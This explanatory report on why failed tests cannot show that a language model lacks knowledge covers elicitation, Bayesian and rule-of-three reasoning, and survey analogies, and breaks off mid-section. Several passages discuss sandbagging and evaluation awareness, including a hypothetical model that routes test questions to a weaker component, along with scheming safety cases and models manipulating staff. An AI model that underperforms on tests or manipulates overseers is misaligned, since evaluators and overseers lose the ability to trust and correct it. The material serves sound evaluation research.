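# Why failing to elicit knowledge from an AI model does not show that the knowledge is absent

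## Why it is easier to show that a model knows something than that it does not

AI developers sometimes claim that a model lacks certain knowledge. A company may say that its model cannot help anyone culture a dangerous virus, or that a model for one science has learned nothing about any other subject. The usual evidence is that testers questioned the model, tried other ways of drawing the knowledge out, and got nothing. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can hold information that a given set of questions does not bring out. Regulators and customers who rely on such claims therefore need a way to judge how strongly a failed search supports them.

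### Language models and the means of searching them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developers train it on examples rather than writing its knowledge into it by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the network makes mistakes. These strengths are numbers called parameters. A large model has billions or trillions of them, and what it has learned is spread across them. Nobody can search them for a fact as one would search an encyclopedia, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

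In this report, a model "knows" something if its parameters hold the information or skill in a form that can affect its output, whether or not the model has any awareness.

Since direct inspection is so limited, testers depend on elicitation, which is any procedure meant to make a model show what it knows or can do. The simplest is to type in a question, or prompt, and read the answer. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the UK government, also uses more elaborate methods. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by AISI, lists prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it tools such as a command line or internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold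 increase in training computation. Two competent teams can therefore test the same model and reach quite different estimates of its abilities.

Testers with deeper access to a model can also use fine-tuning and probes. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and it can lead the model to display something it did not display before. Probes use activations, the numbers that the units in a network produce while the model processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from these numbers, such as whether the writer of the text is angry. It may pick up information that never appears in the model's answers.

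### Why developers claim that a model lacks knowledge

An absence claim is a statement that a model lacks particular knowledge or a particular skill. Most absence claims that matter concern safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A developer who could support the claim that its model lacked this ability would have had less need of those safeguards.

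Some developers try to make an absence claim true by controlling what the model learns. They can filter harmful material out of the training data. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls this technique promising but warns that the datasets are so large that developers can hardly be sure they have removed every instance. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have reported another method. They trained a model so that what it learned about each of four sensitive subjects, including virology and nuclear physics, went into a separate module. Deleting a module removed the matching capability about as effectively as never training on the material, and the removal resisted an attacker's attempts at retraining about as well as data filtering did. Results like these can lead people to make a restriction claim, which is an absence claim about a whole subject, made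 to justify trusting or releasing a model.

The most ambitious restriction proposals concern knowledge of people. In "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019), the AI researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged caution about designs for advanced AI that use models of people, and asked for more work on designs that do not. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, later described a design that avoids such models, called "STEM AI". Developers would train a system purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internals to check that its reasoning stayed within those subjects. The hope is that a system without a detailed picture of human behaviour would be much less able to trick the people in charge of it. Garrabrant also expects oversight to benefit, because inspectors might learn to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, even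 though they could remain unable to tell honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning.

The proposal has drawbacks. Many useful tasks call for some understanding of people, and supervisors who grade a system's reasoning during training give it information about humans. Hubinger adds that a system confined to science problems might still build a second system that is not. But even someone who accepts the proposal has to show that the finished system lacks the knowledge. This kind of absence is among the hardest to show, because the subject is broad and touches almost everything people write.

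In an invented example, a company trains a language model on chemistry papers, reaction databases and laboratory manuals, and sells it as a planner of chemical syntheses. The company says that the model knows nothing about human psychology. It argues that laboratories can therefore let the model work with little supervision, since the model would not know how to flatter, pressure or mislead the staff. As evidence, the company reports that its testers asked the model 200 questions about psychology and did not get one correct answer. A regulator has to decide whether to believe the claim.

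### One success against every possible failure

The claim that a model knows something and the claim that it does not have different logical forms. Let *C* be a set of conditions of access: the prompts, samples, computation, training and tools under which someone might use the model. Let *S(c)* mean that the model reliably shows knowledge of *X* under condition *c*. Then:

- "The model knows *X*" means that *S(c)* holds for at least one *c* in *C*. In symbols, ∃*c* ∈ *C*: *S(c)*.
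- "The model lacks *X*" means that *S(c)* fails for every *c* in *C*. In symbols, ∀*c* ∈ *C*: ¬*S(c)*.

Each statement is the negation of the other, but they require very different evidence. A single condition under which the model reliably succeeds proves that it knows *X*. Failure under one condition, or even a thousand, leaves the rest of *C* open unless there is reason to think that the tested conditions are representative. The chemistry company's 200 questions also cover less of *C* than their number suggests. If the testers asked them all in English, in one format, with one answer each and no tools, they varied the topic but little else, and so learned a lot about only a small part of *C*.

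*C* can grow, for example when somebody invents a better prompting technique. Every earlier demonstration of knowledge still holds, because the condition that produced it is still in *C*. But earlier claims of absence were based only on the older techniques, so testers have to check them again using the new one.

Mathematicians regularly prove negative claims, such as the theorem that there is no largest prime number. A tester can also prove a negative claim about a language model if there are few enough conditions to test them all. For example, anyone can check the claim "With its random choices switched off, this model gives no correct answer to these 200 questions in exactly this wording" by running the 200 questions on a fixed setup. The company's claim is hard to prove because it covers too many conditions to test. Users can type any text they like, and no one has a mathematical proof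 about the model that would cover all of it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) states that the worst behaviour testers find typically gives only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. One of its examples is from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how strongly its model GPT-4o tended to agree with users, including about self-harm. Researchers disagree about whether better evaluations could supply an upper bound, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* even defines a capability evaluation as something that produces one.

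Published papers often leave out the conditions under which a model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. Among papers on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, only 2.2% of the abstracts and 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether that feature was on, although it matters a great deal. The paper gives a hypothetical example in which researchers test a small model with reasoning off, no tools and no web search, and the abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A clinician who reads only the abstract could reasonably conclude that no language model can diagnose patients. The audit included positive as well as negative conclusions and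 did not rerun any tests, so its figures measure how often papers omit the conditions, not how many of the conclusions are wrong. But the omission does more damage to a negative result, because readers can learn from a success that success is possible without knowing the conditions, but they need the conditions to interpret a failure.

### Correct answers that do not show knowledge

Showing that a model knows something is easier, but the definition of *S(c)* includes the word "reliably" because a correct answer may be a guess. On a question with four options, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence. Blind guessing would produce ten correct answers in a row only about once in a million attempts. However, a model can do better than blind guessing without knowing the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that multiple-choice formats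 let models reach correct answers by shortcuts, which inflates their scores. If the correct option in a badly made psychology test tends to be the longest one, the chemistry model could score well by favouring long options.

A second source of error is data contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include questions that testers later use. There have been many opportunities for this to happen. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Balloccu and colleagues of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed roughly 4.7 million test items to the models within about a year.

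In the extreme case, a program could pass the psychology test using only a lookup table with 200 rows, each holding one question from the test and its correct answer. The program would score 100%, but it would return nothing if asked any other question, or one of the same questions in different words. Nobody could tell its test answers from those of a trained psychologist, who could also answer questions outside the table. So even a perfect score supports a claim to knowledge only if we also assume that the success extends beyond the test.

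The example shows what a tester has to add, though no one believes that a working language model is a table of this sort. The table will fail as soon as the tester asks new questions, rewords the old ones, or asks for a principle to be applied to a new case. These tests are easy to run, and the tester can stop once the model has passed them under one condition of access, whereas someone who wants to confirm that knowledge is absent has no comparable stopping point.

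Negative results have a counterpart to the lookup table. A model could recognise the test questions and send them to a weaker component that gets them wrong, while sending every other question to a component that has the knowledge. Its test results would match those of a model without the knowledge. This case is more plausible than the lookup table. Experimenters have observed models performing worse in evaluations than in other contexts, which is called sandbagging, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

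### When a failed search is evidence

The chemistry company is in effect arguing that the model does not know psychology, since nobody has shown that it does. Logicians call this fallacy the argument from ignorance, a name that probably goes back to the philosopher John Locke. The reasoning fails because a lack of proof may reflect only a lack of effort, and the company could reach the same conclusion without testing the model at all. A regulator would make the same mistake by concluding that the model knows psychology because nobody has shown that it doesn't.

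A failed search can be evidence of absence. The evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to succeed if there had been something to find, and it is very weak if the search had almost no chance of succeeding. When a large and careful trial of a new drug finds no harmful effects, doctors rightly treat the result as evidence of safety, because a harmful drug would probably have produced visible harm in the trial. A trial of ten people over one week would justify much less confidence, and neither trial would provide much evidence about harm that takes twenty years to develop.

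Psychologists who study amnesia face much the same problem. A patient who cannot recall an event may have lost the memory, or may still have it but lack the cue that would bring it back. Some doubt that anyone can show a memory trace is completely absent, because there is always another cue to try. Even so, a patient's failure to respond to a cue that normally works is stronger evidence that the memory is gone than a failure to respond to a vague one.

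The company's 200 failures therefore carry weight only if we know how often a model that has the knowledge answers questions like these correctly. Suppose the chemistry model learned to reply only with reaction schemes and lists of reagents. It would then fail an essay question on grief even if its parameters contained the knowledge needed to answer it. A regulator could check for this in an afternoon by giving the model 200 chemistry questions in the same essay format. If the model fails those too, the format explains the failures, and the psychology test does not show whether the model knows psychology.

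## Stating exactly what the model is said not to know

The sentence "The model does not know *X*" can mean at least five different things. Suppose *X* is the well-known finding in social psychology that people often go along with a group's answer even when they can see it is wrong. The table lists what the chemistry company might mean, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim | What would refute it | What could support it |
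|---|---|---|
| The model does not state *X* in ordinary use | One ordinary conversation in which it states *X* | A large random sample of real conversations |
| Nobody can get the model to recall *X* | A prompt, or fine-tuning that does not supply *X*, after which the model reliably states it | Failed searches by methods that have worked on models with similar knowledge |
| The model's parameters do not encode *X* | Recall of *X*, or signs that stored knowledge of *X* affects the model's other output | Failed searches of the model's internals, and training records in which *X* does not appear |
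| The model cannot work *X* out from what its parameters encode | A correct derivation of *X* | Failures with ample time to reason, including on easier derivations |
| The model cannot obtain *X* with tools | One successful lookup | An inspection of everything the tools can reach |

The list forms a scale only if each claim includes all the claims above it. By itself, the claim that the parameters do not encode *X* does not rule out that the model will later state *X*, because it could infer *X* from something else it learned. For example, a laboratory manual may tell technicians to write down their readings before they compare them. A model that has learned this rule could infer *X* by working out the rule's purpose, without having read any psychology.

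A model that never states something unprompted may still state it on request. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports a gap between what three language models could produce and what they did produce in 300 ordinary trials of story-writing and problem-solving. In 90 further trials, the researchers explicitly asked for the type of solution they were studying, and the models produced it 80 to 87% of the time. This follow-up was exploratory, but even a rough figure is enough to refute the claim that a model cannot say something.

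A model that fails to provide knowledge on request may still encode it in its parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A child who understands that other people can be mistaken may fail a false-belief test, which checks for this understanding, because the wording of the question confuses her. Similarly, a language model may be unable to answer the same test in the required format even though the probabilities it assigns to different answers show that it has the competence.

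In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model encodes a fact separately from whether it knows the fact. They sampled eight answers to each question. A fact counted as encoded if more than half the answers were correct on at least one of two tasks that gave the model the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact. It counted as known if more than half were correct on each of four questions that varied in wording and direction.

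This standard makes it hard to credit a model with knowing a fact, and therefore easy to deny that the model knows it. A model that fails any one of the four questions does not "know" the fact, so a developer could truthfully report that a model does not know something it states correctly in answer to the other three. To deny that the model encodes the fact, the developer would have to show that it fails both tasks that use the original passage. Calderon and colleagues also found some facts that a model did not appear to encode but got right once it could reason before answering. The model may have inferred these facts or guessed correctly, or the encoding tasks may have failed to detect them.

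### The claim that a safety argument needs

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, discuss such arguments for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They write the risk as a product:

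P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

An inability argument is a structured case that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. One way to make this argument here is to show that the first factor is close to zero. Records of ordinary use do little to show this, because a model that has manipulated nobody in 10,000 conversations may still be able to. In that case, the records are evidence only about whether the model will manipulate people.

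The chemistry company is making an inability argument. It claims that laboratories can supervise the model less because the model could not mislead their staff. It therefore has to show that the model has no stored facts about how people react and cannot work out their reactions. If the model has a web browser, the company also has to show that the model cannot look the information up. The company does not strictly have to prove that the parameters encode no psychology, because knowledge that nothing could bring out or put to use would do no harm. But it must show that the model cannot use such knowledge, as well as that it cannot state it, since a model might word its reports in whatever way wins the staff's approval and still be unable to state a single psychological principle.

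### Filling in the conditions of access

The previous section used *C* for the conditions of access. Anyone who makes an absence claim has to write down what *C* contains, which means filling in a list like this one:

- System: the exact version of the model, and which refusals and output filters are active.
- Prompts: their permitted length, languages and formats, and whether they may try to get round refusals.
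- Samples: how many answers the model gives to each question, and how the tester chooses among them.
- Thinking time: how much the model may write before it answers.
- Training examples: how many a tester may use for fine-tuning, and what they may contain.
- Tools: search engines, databases, code and anything else the model can operate.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers for such details, including limits on computing time and the data used for fine-tuning. It also asks them to list active safeguards, because developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous biology, and a test may then suggest that the knowledge is gone when a determined attacker could still retrieve it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds how testers accessed the model,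 since they may reach the same model through a raw programming interface or a chat assistant.

Small restrictions can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a calculation in which a tester weakens nine settings, and each change leaves the model with 90% of its previous success rate. After all nine changes, the model has 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of its original rate. The calculation treats the settings as independent, but in practice a strong setting can partly make up for a weak one.

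Without the list, nobody can test the claim. Suppose a tester fine-tunes the chemistry model on 500 examples and it begins to answer questions about grief. The company replies that its claim covered only the model as sold. A second tester gets correct answers by drawing 1,000 samples per question, and the company replies that no customer would do that. Either reply might be reasonable. But if the company can add a condition after every unwelcome result, no result could count against its claim, so a failed search is not evidence for it.

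The entries on the list should follow from the situations the safety argument has to cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the EU's code of practice for AI as requiring signatories to match their elicitation both to the model's expected use and to the abilities of people who might misuse it. If the chemistry company runs the model on its own computers and customers can only type prompts, it may have grounds to leave out fine-tuning by customers. If it publishes the parameters, anyone with the equipment can fine-tune the model, and the list has to allow for that.

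### Ability as a conditional

Even with a complete list, it is not obvious what it means to be able to do something one is not doing. A common answer in philosophy treats ability as a conditional. In the version discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a person is able to do *A* if and only if she would do *A* if she tried. This explains how someone sitting in silence can be able to speak French.

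The account has well-known counterexamples. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being so averse to red sweets that he could not bring himself to touch one. He would succeed if he chose to take one, so the conditional is true, but he seems unable to do so. The opposite problem arises when a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so the conditional is false on that occasion, although she has the ability. Romy Jaster's account fits the golfer better because it requires success only in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which the person intends to act.

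Objects raise a similar problem. A fragile glass would normally break when struck, but it would survive if it were wrapped in packing material. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's disposition to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) also describes "finks", which change the disposition itself at the moment of testing, such as a device that makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it.

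An output filter that blocks every answer about psychology is a mask, because the model behind it can still answer even though the product customers use cannot. The philosophers Choi and Gundersen would instead say that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, but not disposed to break when struck. Whether or not they are right about the glass, their approach is useful for absence claims because it includes the conditions in the claim. "The model gives no correct answers with the filter on" may be true even if the model gives correct answers with the filter off.

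Some philosophers have adapted the conditional account to language models without assuming that models have intentions. On their version, a model counts as "trying" to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at that task. Testers can check this by varying the question. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when they change 23 to 24, but not when they replace the plus sign with the word "plus". The model has the ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions where it is trying.

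This test would help a regulator interpret the chemistry company's 200 failures. A model that answers all the questions with much the same list of reagents is not attempting them. If the model's answers respond to the details of each question and are still wrong, the failures are much better evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

### A model that would succeed but never tries

Now suppose the company has trained its model to refuse every question about people, and no prompt gets around the refusals. The model's parameters still encode everything in an introductory psychology course. On the conditional account, the model can answer, because it would answer correctly if it tried. But the account requires a tester to set aside the refusals, which leaves no answers to grade, so the test provides no evidence that the knowledge is absent.

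Lehrer's example suggests instead that if nothing can make the model try, then in an ordinary sense it cannot answer. Randolph Clarke raised a similar objection to defining ability as a disposition to succeed when trying. He argued that someone may have an unimpaired capacity and still be unable to act if an obstacle outside her control would stop her. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, likewise argue that such definitions inherit some of the problems of the simple conditional. The model is also an awkward case because its refusals come from the same parameters as its knowledge, and philosophers disagree about whether an object can have a disposition that one of its own properties blocks.

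A regulator can reach a decision without resolving this dispute. The invented model's parameters encode the knowledge, even though no prompt brings it out. This difference matters if somebody can remove the refusals, for instance by fine-tuning, or if the model can use the knowledge without being asked about it. A model trained to refuse questions about people can still draw on what it has learned about them when it writes a progress report for the staff, which is the situation the company's argument was supposed to cover.

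### Rewriting the chemistry company's claim

Taken literally, "The model knows nothing about human psychology" is almost certainly false, because the company trained the model on laboratory manuals, which warn that tired people misread labels. The company needs to say which part of psychology it means, and that should be the part its safety argument depends on. To flatter, pressure or mislead the staff, a model would have to predict what people will believe, feel or do, or write text that changes it. It would not need to know the names of famous psychologists or the dates of their experiments, so a test of such facts could miss a model that is very good at influencing people.

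The company also has to say what success rate counts as knowing. As Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position*, treating a score as evidence of a capability already assumes some theory of what being capable means. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for a model's probability of solving a given problem. Below a tiny value, *ε*, success is practically impossible, and above a chosen value, *δ*, it is reliable. Many problems fall in between. A model that answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts does not know the answer by any ordinary standard. But a user who draws 1,000 independent answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one that is correct, which is enough if the user can recognise it. A developer who wants to say "cannot" therefore has to show more than a success rate below *δ*. In a multiple-choice test, the natural comparison is the score expected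 from guessing.

With invented numbers, the company's claim might become:

> We tested version 2.1 of the model with its refusal training and output filters removed. It scores no more than 30% on 2,000 new four-option questions about what a person in a described situation will believe, feel or do, where guessing scores 25%. This limit holds for any prompt of up to 5,000 words that does not teach psychology, even if the model reasons for up to 20,000 words before each answer and we take the most frequent of up to 100 answers. It also holds after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 examples that contain no psychology. The model's only tool is our reaction database. Under the same conditions, staff who read the model's attempts to talk them out of a safety check skip the check no more often than staff who read a plain request to skip it.

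A regulator can dispute any of these entries, for example by asking for longer prompts. A tester can refute the claim by finding one permitted prompt that gets the model to score 45%. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish this kind of information, including which results would rule a capability in or out and what would show that their conclusion is wrong.

The rewritten claim still covers too many prompts to test them all, but it makes clear that none of the company's 200 questions tested the claim about influencing staff.

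## What a run of failed attempts is worth

The company's 200 questions did at least test whether the model could state psychological facts, and it failed every time. How much should that lower a regulator's estimate of the chance that it knows any? Surgeons, ecologists and veterinary authorities face similar questions when they want to show that a complication, an animal or a disease is absent, and much of their mathematics applies here.

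### Updating on a single failure

Let *γ* be the probability, before any testing, that the model has the knowledge. Let *p*, the detection probability, be the chance that one attempt reveals the knowledge if the model has it. Assume for now that a model without the knowledge always fails.

A failure can then come about in two ways. Either the model has the knowledge and the attempt misses it, which has probability *γ*(1 − *p*), or the model lacks the knowledge, which has probability 1 − *γ*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the first of these by their sum:

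P(model knows | one failure) = *γ*(1 − *p*) / [*γ*(1 − *p*) + 1 − *γ*]

If the probability *γ* that a model has the knowledge is 0.5 before testing, and an attempt has a probability *p* of 0.2 of eliciting it when it is present, one failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to 44%. If *p* is 0.8, one failure lowers it to 17%.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the model knows divided by the probability that it does not. Each failure multiplies the odds by 1 − *p*, so *N* independent failures multiply them by (1 − *p*)^*N*. Ten such failures at *p* = 0.2 lower the probability that the model knows from 50% to about 10%.

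A model without the knowledge can sometimes succeed too, by guessing or because the prompt gives the answer away. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a version of the rule that allows for this. If a test succeeds at rate *q*₁ when the knowledge is present and at rate *q*₀ when it is absent, each failure multiplies the odds that it is present by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). With rates of 90% and 10%, a single failure divides the odds by nine. With rates of 90% and 85%, it divides them by only 1.5. A regulator who is told that a method works on 90% of knowledgeable models therefore also needs to know how often it succeeds on models without the knowledge.

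### The rule of three

Often nobody knows *p*. A tester can still ask which success rates are compatible with what happened. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% limit is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

1. (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
2. *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

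If *n* attempts all fail, and *n* is above 30, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*n*, because any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), which credits the formula to Hanley, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications from keyhole operations. Under the rule, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can claim only that the risk is below about 3%.

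For the chemistry company, 200 failures put the limit at 1.5%. That limit applies to how often the model correctly answers questions of this type when testers ask them this way, not to how much psychology its parameters encode.

The limit also does not rule out rare successes, which matter when a user can sample many answers. Kaur calculates that a model with a true success rate of one in 1,000 would fail all 520 prompts 59% of the time. It takes about 3,000 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no successes below 5%. At a true success rate of one in 100, 299 prompts are enough.

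The rule of three also assumes that a model without the knowledge would score zero. On 200 four-option questions, blind guessing would produce about 50 correct answers, and the chance of getting none right is about one in 10²⁵. If the company's questions had been in that format, the model's score of zero would suggest a scoring error, or that the model recognised the right answers and avoided them.

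### When ecologists stop looking

Ecologists who fail to find a species have to decide when to stop looking. Petitot, Manceau and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability*, surveyed amphibians in 49 ponds in southern France and used a formula that they credit to Wintle and colleagues:

*N* = [logit(*α*) − logit(*γ*)] / log(1 − *p*)

- *N* is the number of visits needed, all without a sighting.
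- *α* is the highest probability that the surveyor will accept of the species being there after all.
- *γ* is the probability that the species is there, before the first visit. Petitot and colleagues took it from past records of ponds in the area.
- *p* is the chance of detecting the species on one visit, if it is there.
- logit(*x*) is log[*x*/(1 − *x*)], the logarithm of the odds.

The formula is Bayes' rule rearranged. After *N* failures the odds are *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting them equal to *α*/(1 − *α*), taking logarithms and solving for *N* gives the result. (Petitot and colleagues describe *α* as the probability of not seeing the species, but the formula follows from Bayes' rule only with the definition above.)

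The detection probability, *p*, is hard to estimate because a surveyor cannot learn it from places where the species may be absent. Murn and Holloway (2016), in *Using areas of known occupancy to identify sources of variation*, therefore studied white-headed vultures in places where they knew the birds were present, making 359 visits to 17 active breeding territories in South Africa's Kruger National Park. The average detection probability was 0.207 per visit, so even an experienced observer in the right place usually missed a large, conspicuous bird. They concluded that it takes 13 visits without a sighting to be 95% confident that the species is absent, and 21 to be 99% confident.

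Murn and Holloway used a simpler formula without *γ*, in which the number of visits is log(1 − *F*)/log(1 − *p*) and *F* is the desired chance of at least one sighting. (When *F* is 99%, their rounded value of *p* gives 20 visits instead of 21.) The two formulas give almost the same result when *γ* is 0.5, but they diverge for other values. With the vultures' *p* and an *α* of 5%, the longer formula gives 4 visits if *γ* is 0.1 and 23 if *γ* is 0.9.

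Murn and Holloway warn against confusing the chance of detecting a species that is present with the chance that an undetected species is present, a mistake called the inverse fallacy. A developer commits this fallacy by saying, "Our tests would find this knowledge 95% of the time, so there is only a 5% chance that the model has it." If a regulator was 90% sure before the tests that the model had the knowledge, the probability that it does is still 31% after the tests fail to find it.

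How low *α* should be depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur derives from decision theory that if releasing an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as delaying a safe one, release is justified only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/*L*. For *L* = 100, the probability that the model is unsafe must be at most about 1%.

The number of visits needed to be confident of absence also depends on how thorough each visit is. Ward, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Optimising monitoring efforts for secretive snakes*, looked for grass snakes in Jersey, partly by checking under covers they had laid out as shelter. With an average of 95 covers per site, the probability of detection per visit was 0.33, and seven visits gave 95% confidence of absence. (The formula gives 7.5, so a cautious surveyor would make eight.) With ten covers per site, as in the existing national monitoring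 scheme, the probability fell to 0.19 and 15 visits were needed. The scheme made four visits, which would leave about a 43% chance of missing snakes that were present.

Ward and colleagues had to estimate *p* from limited data, so they also report ranges for these requirements. The estimate of seven visits has a range of 5 to 12, and the estimate of 15 has a range of 7 to 30. Someone testing a language model has the same problem if they estimate *p* from a handful of other models.

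Detection also gets harder when there is less to detect. In 2014 a trap on the Pacific island of Rota caught a brown treesnake, an invasive species, and a response team searched 639 kilometres of transects for more. In *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*, Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues (2018) calculated the team's chance of finding at least one snake. It was 99% if Rota had one snake for every four hectares, but 17% if it had one for every 100 hectares. The failed search is therefore strong evidence against a dense population but very weak evidence against a sparse one. Likewise, a test that would almost certainly expose a model trained on whole psychology textbooks may easily miss one that has picked up a few useful facts about how people respond to flattery.

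### Why veterinary authorities speak of negligible risk

Proving that a population is free of an infection would require a perfect test on every animal, which is impossible (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*). Veterinary authorities instead assume that the infection is present at or above a level chosen in advance, called the design prevalence. They reject that assumption only if testing found no cases and would very probably have found one at that level. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever claims the infection is absent.

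Scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, is a practical example. Its incubation period is long, no test can detect it in live animals, and some animals are genetically more susceptible than others. According to Di Piazza, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, these difficulties are why a 2013 EU regulation replaced the status "scrapie-free" with "negligible risk". To qualify, a country must report no cases for at least seven years, while testing enough animals each year to have 95% confidence of detecting the disease at a prevalence above 0.1%. For a random sample from a large population, the rule of three gives about 3,000 animals a year with a perfect test, or about 6,000 with a test that misses half of all infected animals.

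Real samples are not random, and some animals are more likely than others to be infected. Analysts handle this with a scenario tree, a branching diagram that assumes the disease is present at the design prevalence. One set of branches might divide animals by species, the next by whether they went to slaughter or died on the farm, and the last by whether the test detects an infection. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each branch, then add the products for the branches that end in a positive test to get the chance that an animal picked at random would test positive.

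In a simple tree with invented numbers, 10% of the animals die on the farm and the rest are slaughtered. Those that die on the farm are four times as likely to be infected, and the test catches 80% of infections. If overall prevalence were 0.1%, about 0.31% of the animals that died on the farm would be infected, compared with 0.08% of the slaughtered ones. To be 95% confident that prevalence is below 0.1%, an authority would need about 1,200 negative tests on animals that died on the farm, or about 4,900 on slaughtered ones. Someone testing a language model could draw a similar tree, with branches for topic, language and question format, and make most of the attempts where the knowledge is most likely to show.

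The Slovenian case also shows how much can depend on a number that nobody has measured well. In the EU's laboratory evaluations, the scrapie tests detected 99.6% of infections. Data from infected goat herds suggest that the figure in the field may be nearer 50%, and no such data exist for sheep. Di Piazza and colleagues found, using the same test data for both calculations, that Slovenia had tested enough animals in every year from 2016 to 2023 if the tests detect at least 90% of infections, but in only three of those eight years if they detect 80%.

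The previous section's rewritten claim, that the chemistry model scores no more than 30% on four-option questions, already contains something like a design prevalence. Guessing alone would score 25%, and a model that knew the answers to 7% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 30%. The claim therefore does not rule out that the model knows less than 7% of the answers, and the company would have to argue that so little knowledge is harmless.

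### One-sided tests for dangerous capabilities

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. The safety threshold *p*₀ is the lowest success rate that would be a concern. The tester assumes that the model's true rate is at least *p*₀ and rejects this only if *k* or fewer successes in *n* independent trials would then be very unlikely. When *k* is zero, this is the rule of three again. The test also works when there are some successes, as in any multiple-choice exam.

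The chemistry company's 30% limit can serve as *p*₀. With 2,000 independent questions and a 5% risk of error, the company could reject a true rate of 30% or more if the model got about 565 or fewer right. A model that only guesses averages 500, so it would almost always score low enough. With 200 questions, the model would have to get 48 or fewer right, but a guessing model averages 50 and would score that low only about 40% of the time. Statisticians call the smaller test underpowered because it would often fail to show that the true rate is below 30% even if it were.

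Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The developers ran too few trials to support those claims, but the models may still lack the capabilities.

The paper also describes a sequential test. After each trial, the tester compares how well the results so far fit a dangerous success rate with how well they fit a safe one, and stops once the ratio of the two fits passes a limit fixed in advance. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average.

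A developer who tests for many capabilities at once needs more trials for each, because every test is another chance to wrongly conclude that a capability is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk of error by the number of capabilities. For 20 capabilities, a 5% risk becomes 0.25% for each, and zero successes in *n* trials then put the upper limit on the success rate at about 6/*n*, instead of the 3/*n* given by the rule of three.

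### A thousand rewordings of one question

All of these calculations treat the attempts as independent. Suppose another model that has studied psychology answers 30% of the company's questions correctly. If the chemistry model had the same knowledge and the questions were independent, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be about one in 10³¹. That number isn't credible, because the failures may share a cause. If the chemistry model replies to every question with a list of reagents, whatever caused the first failure also caused the other 199.

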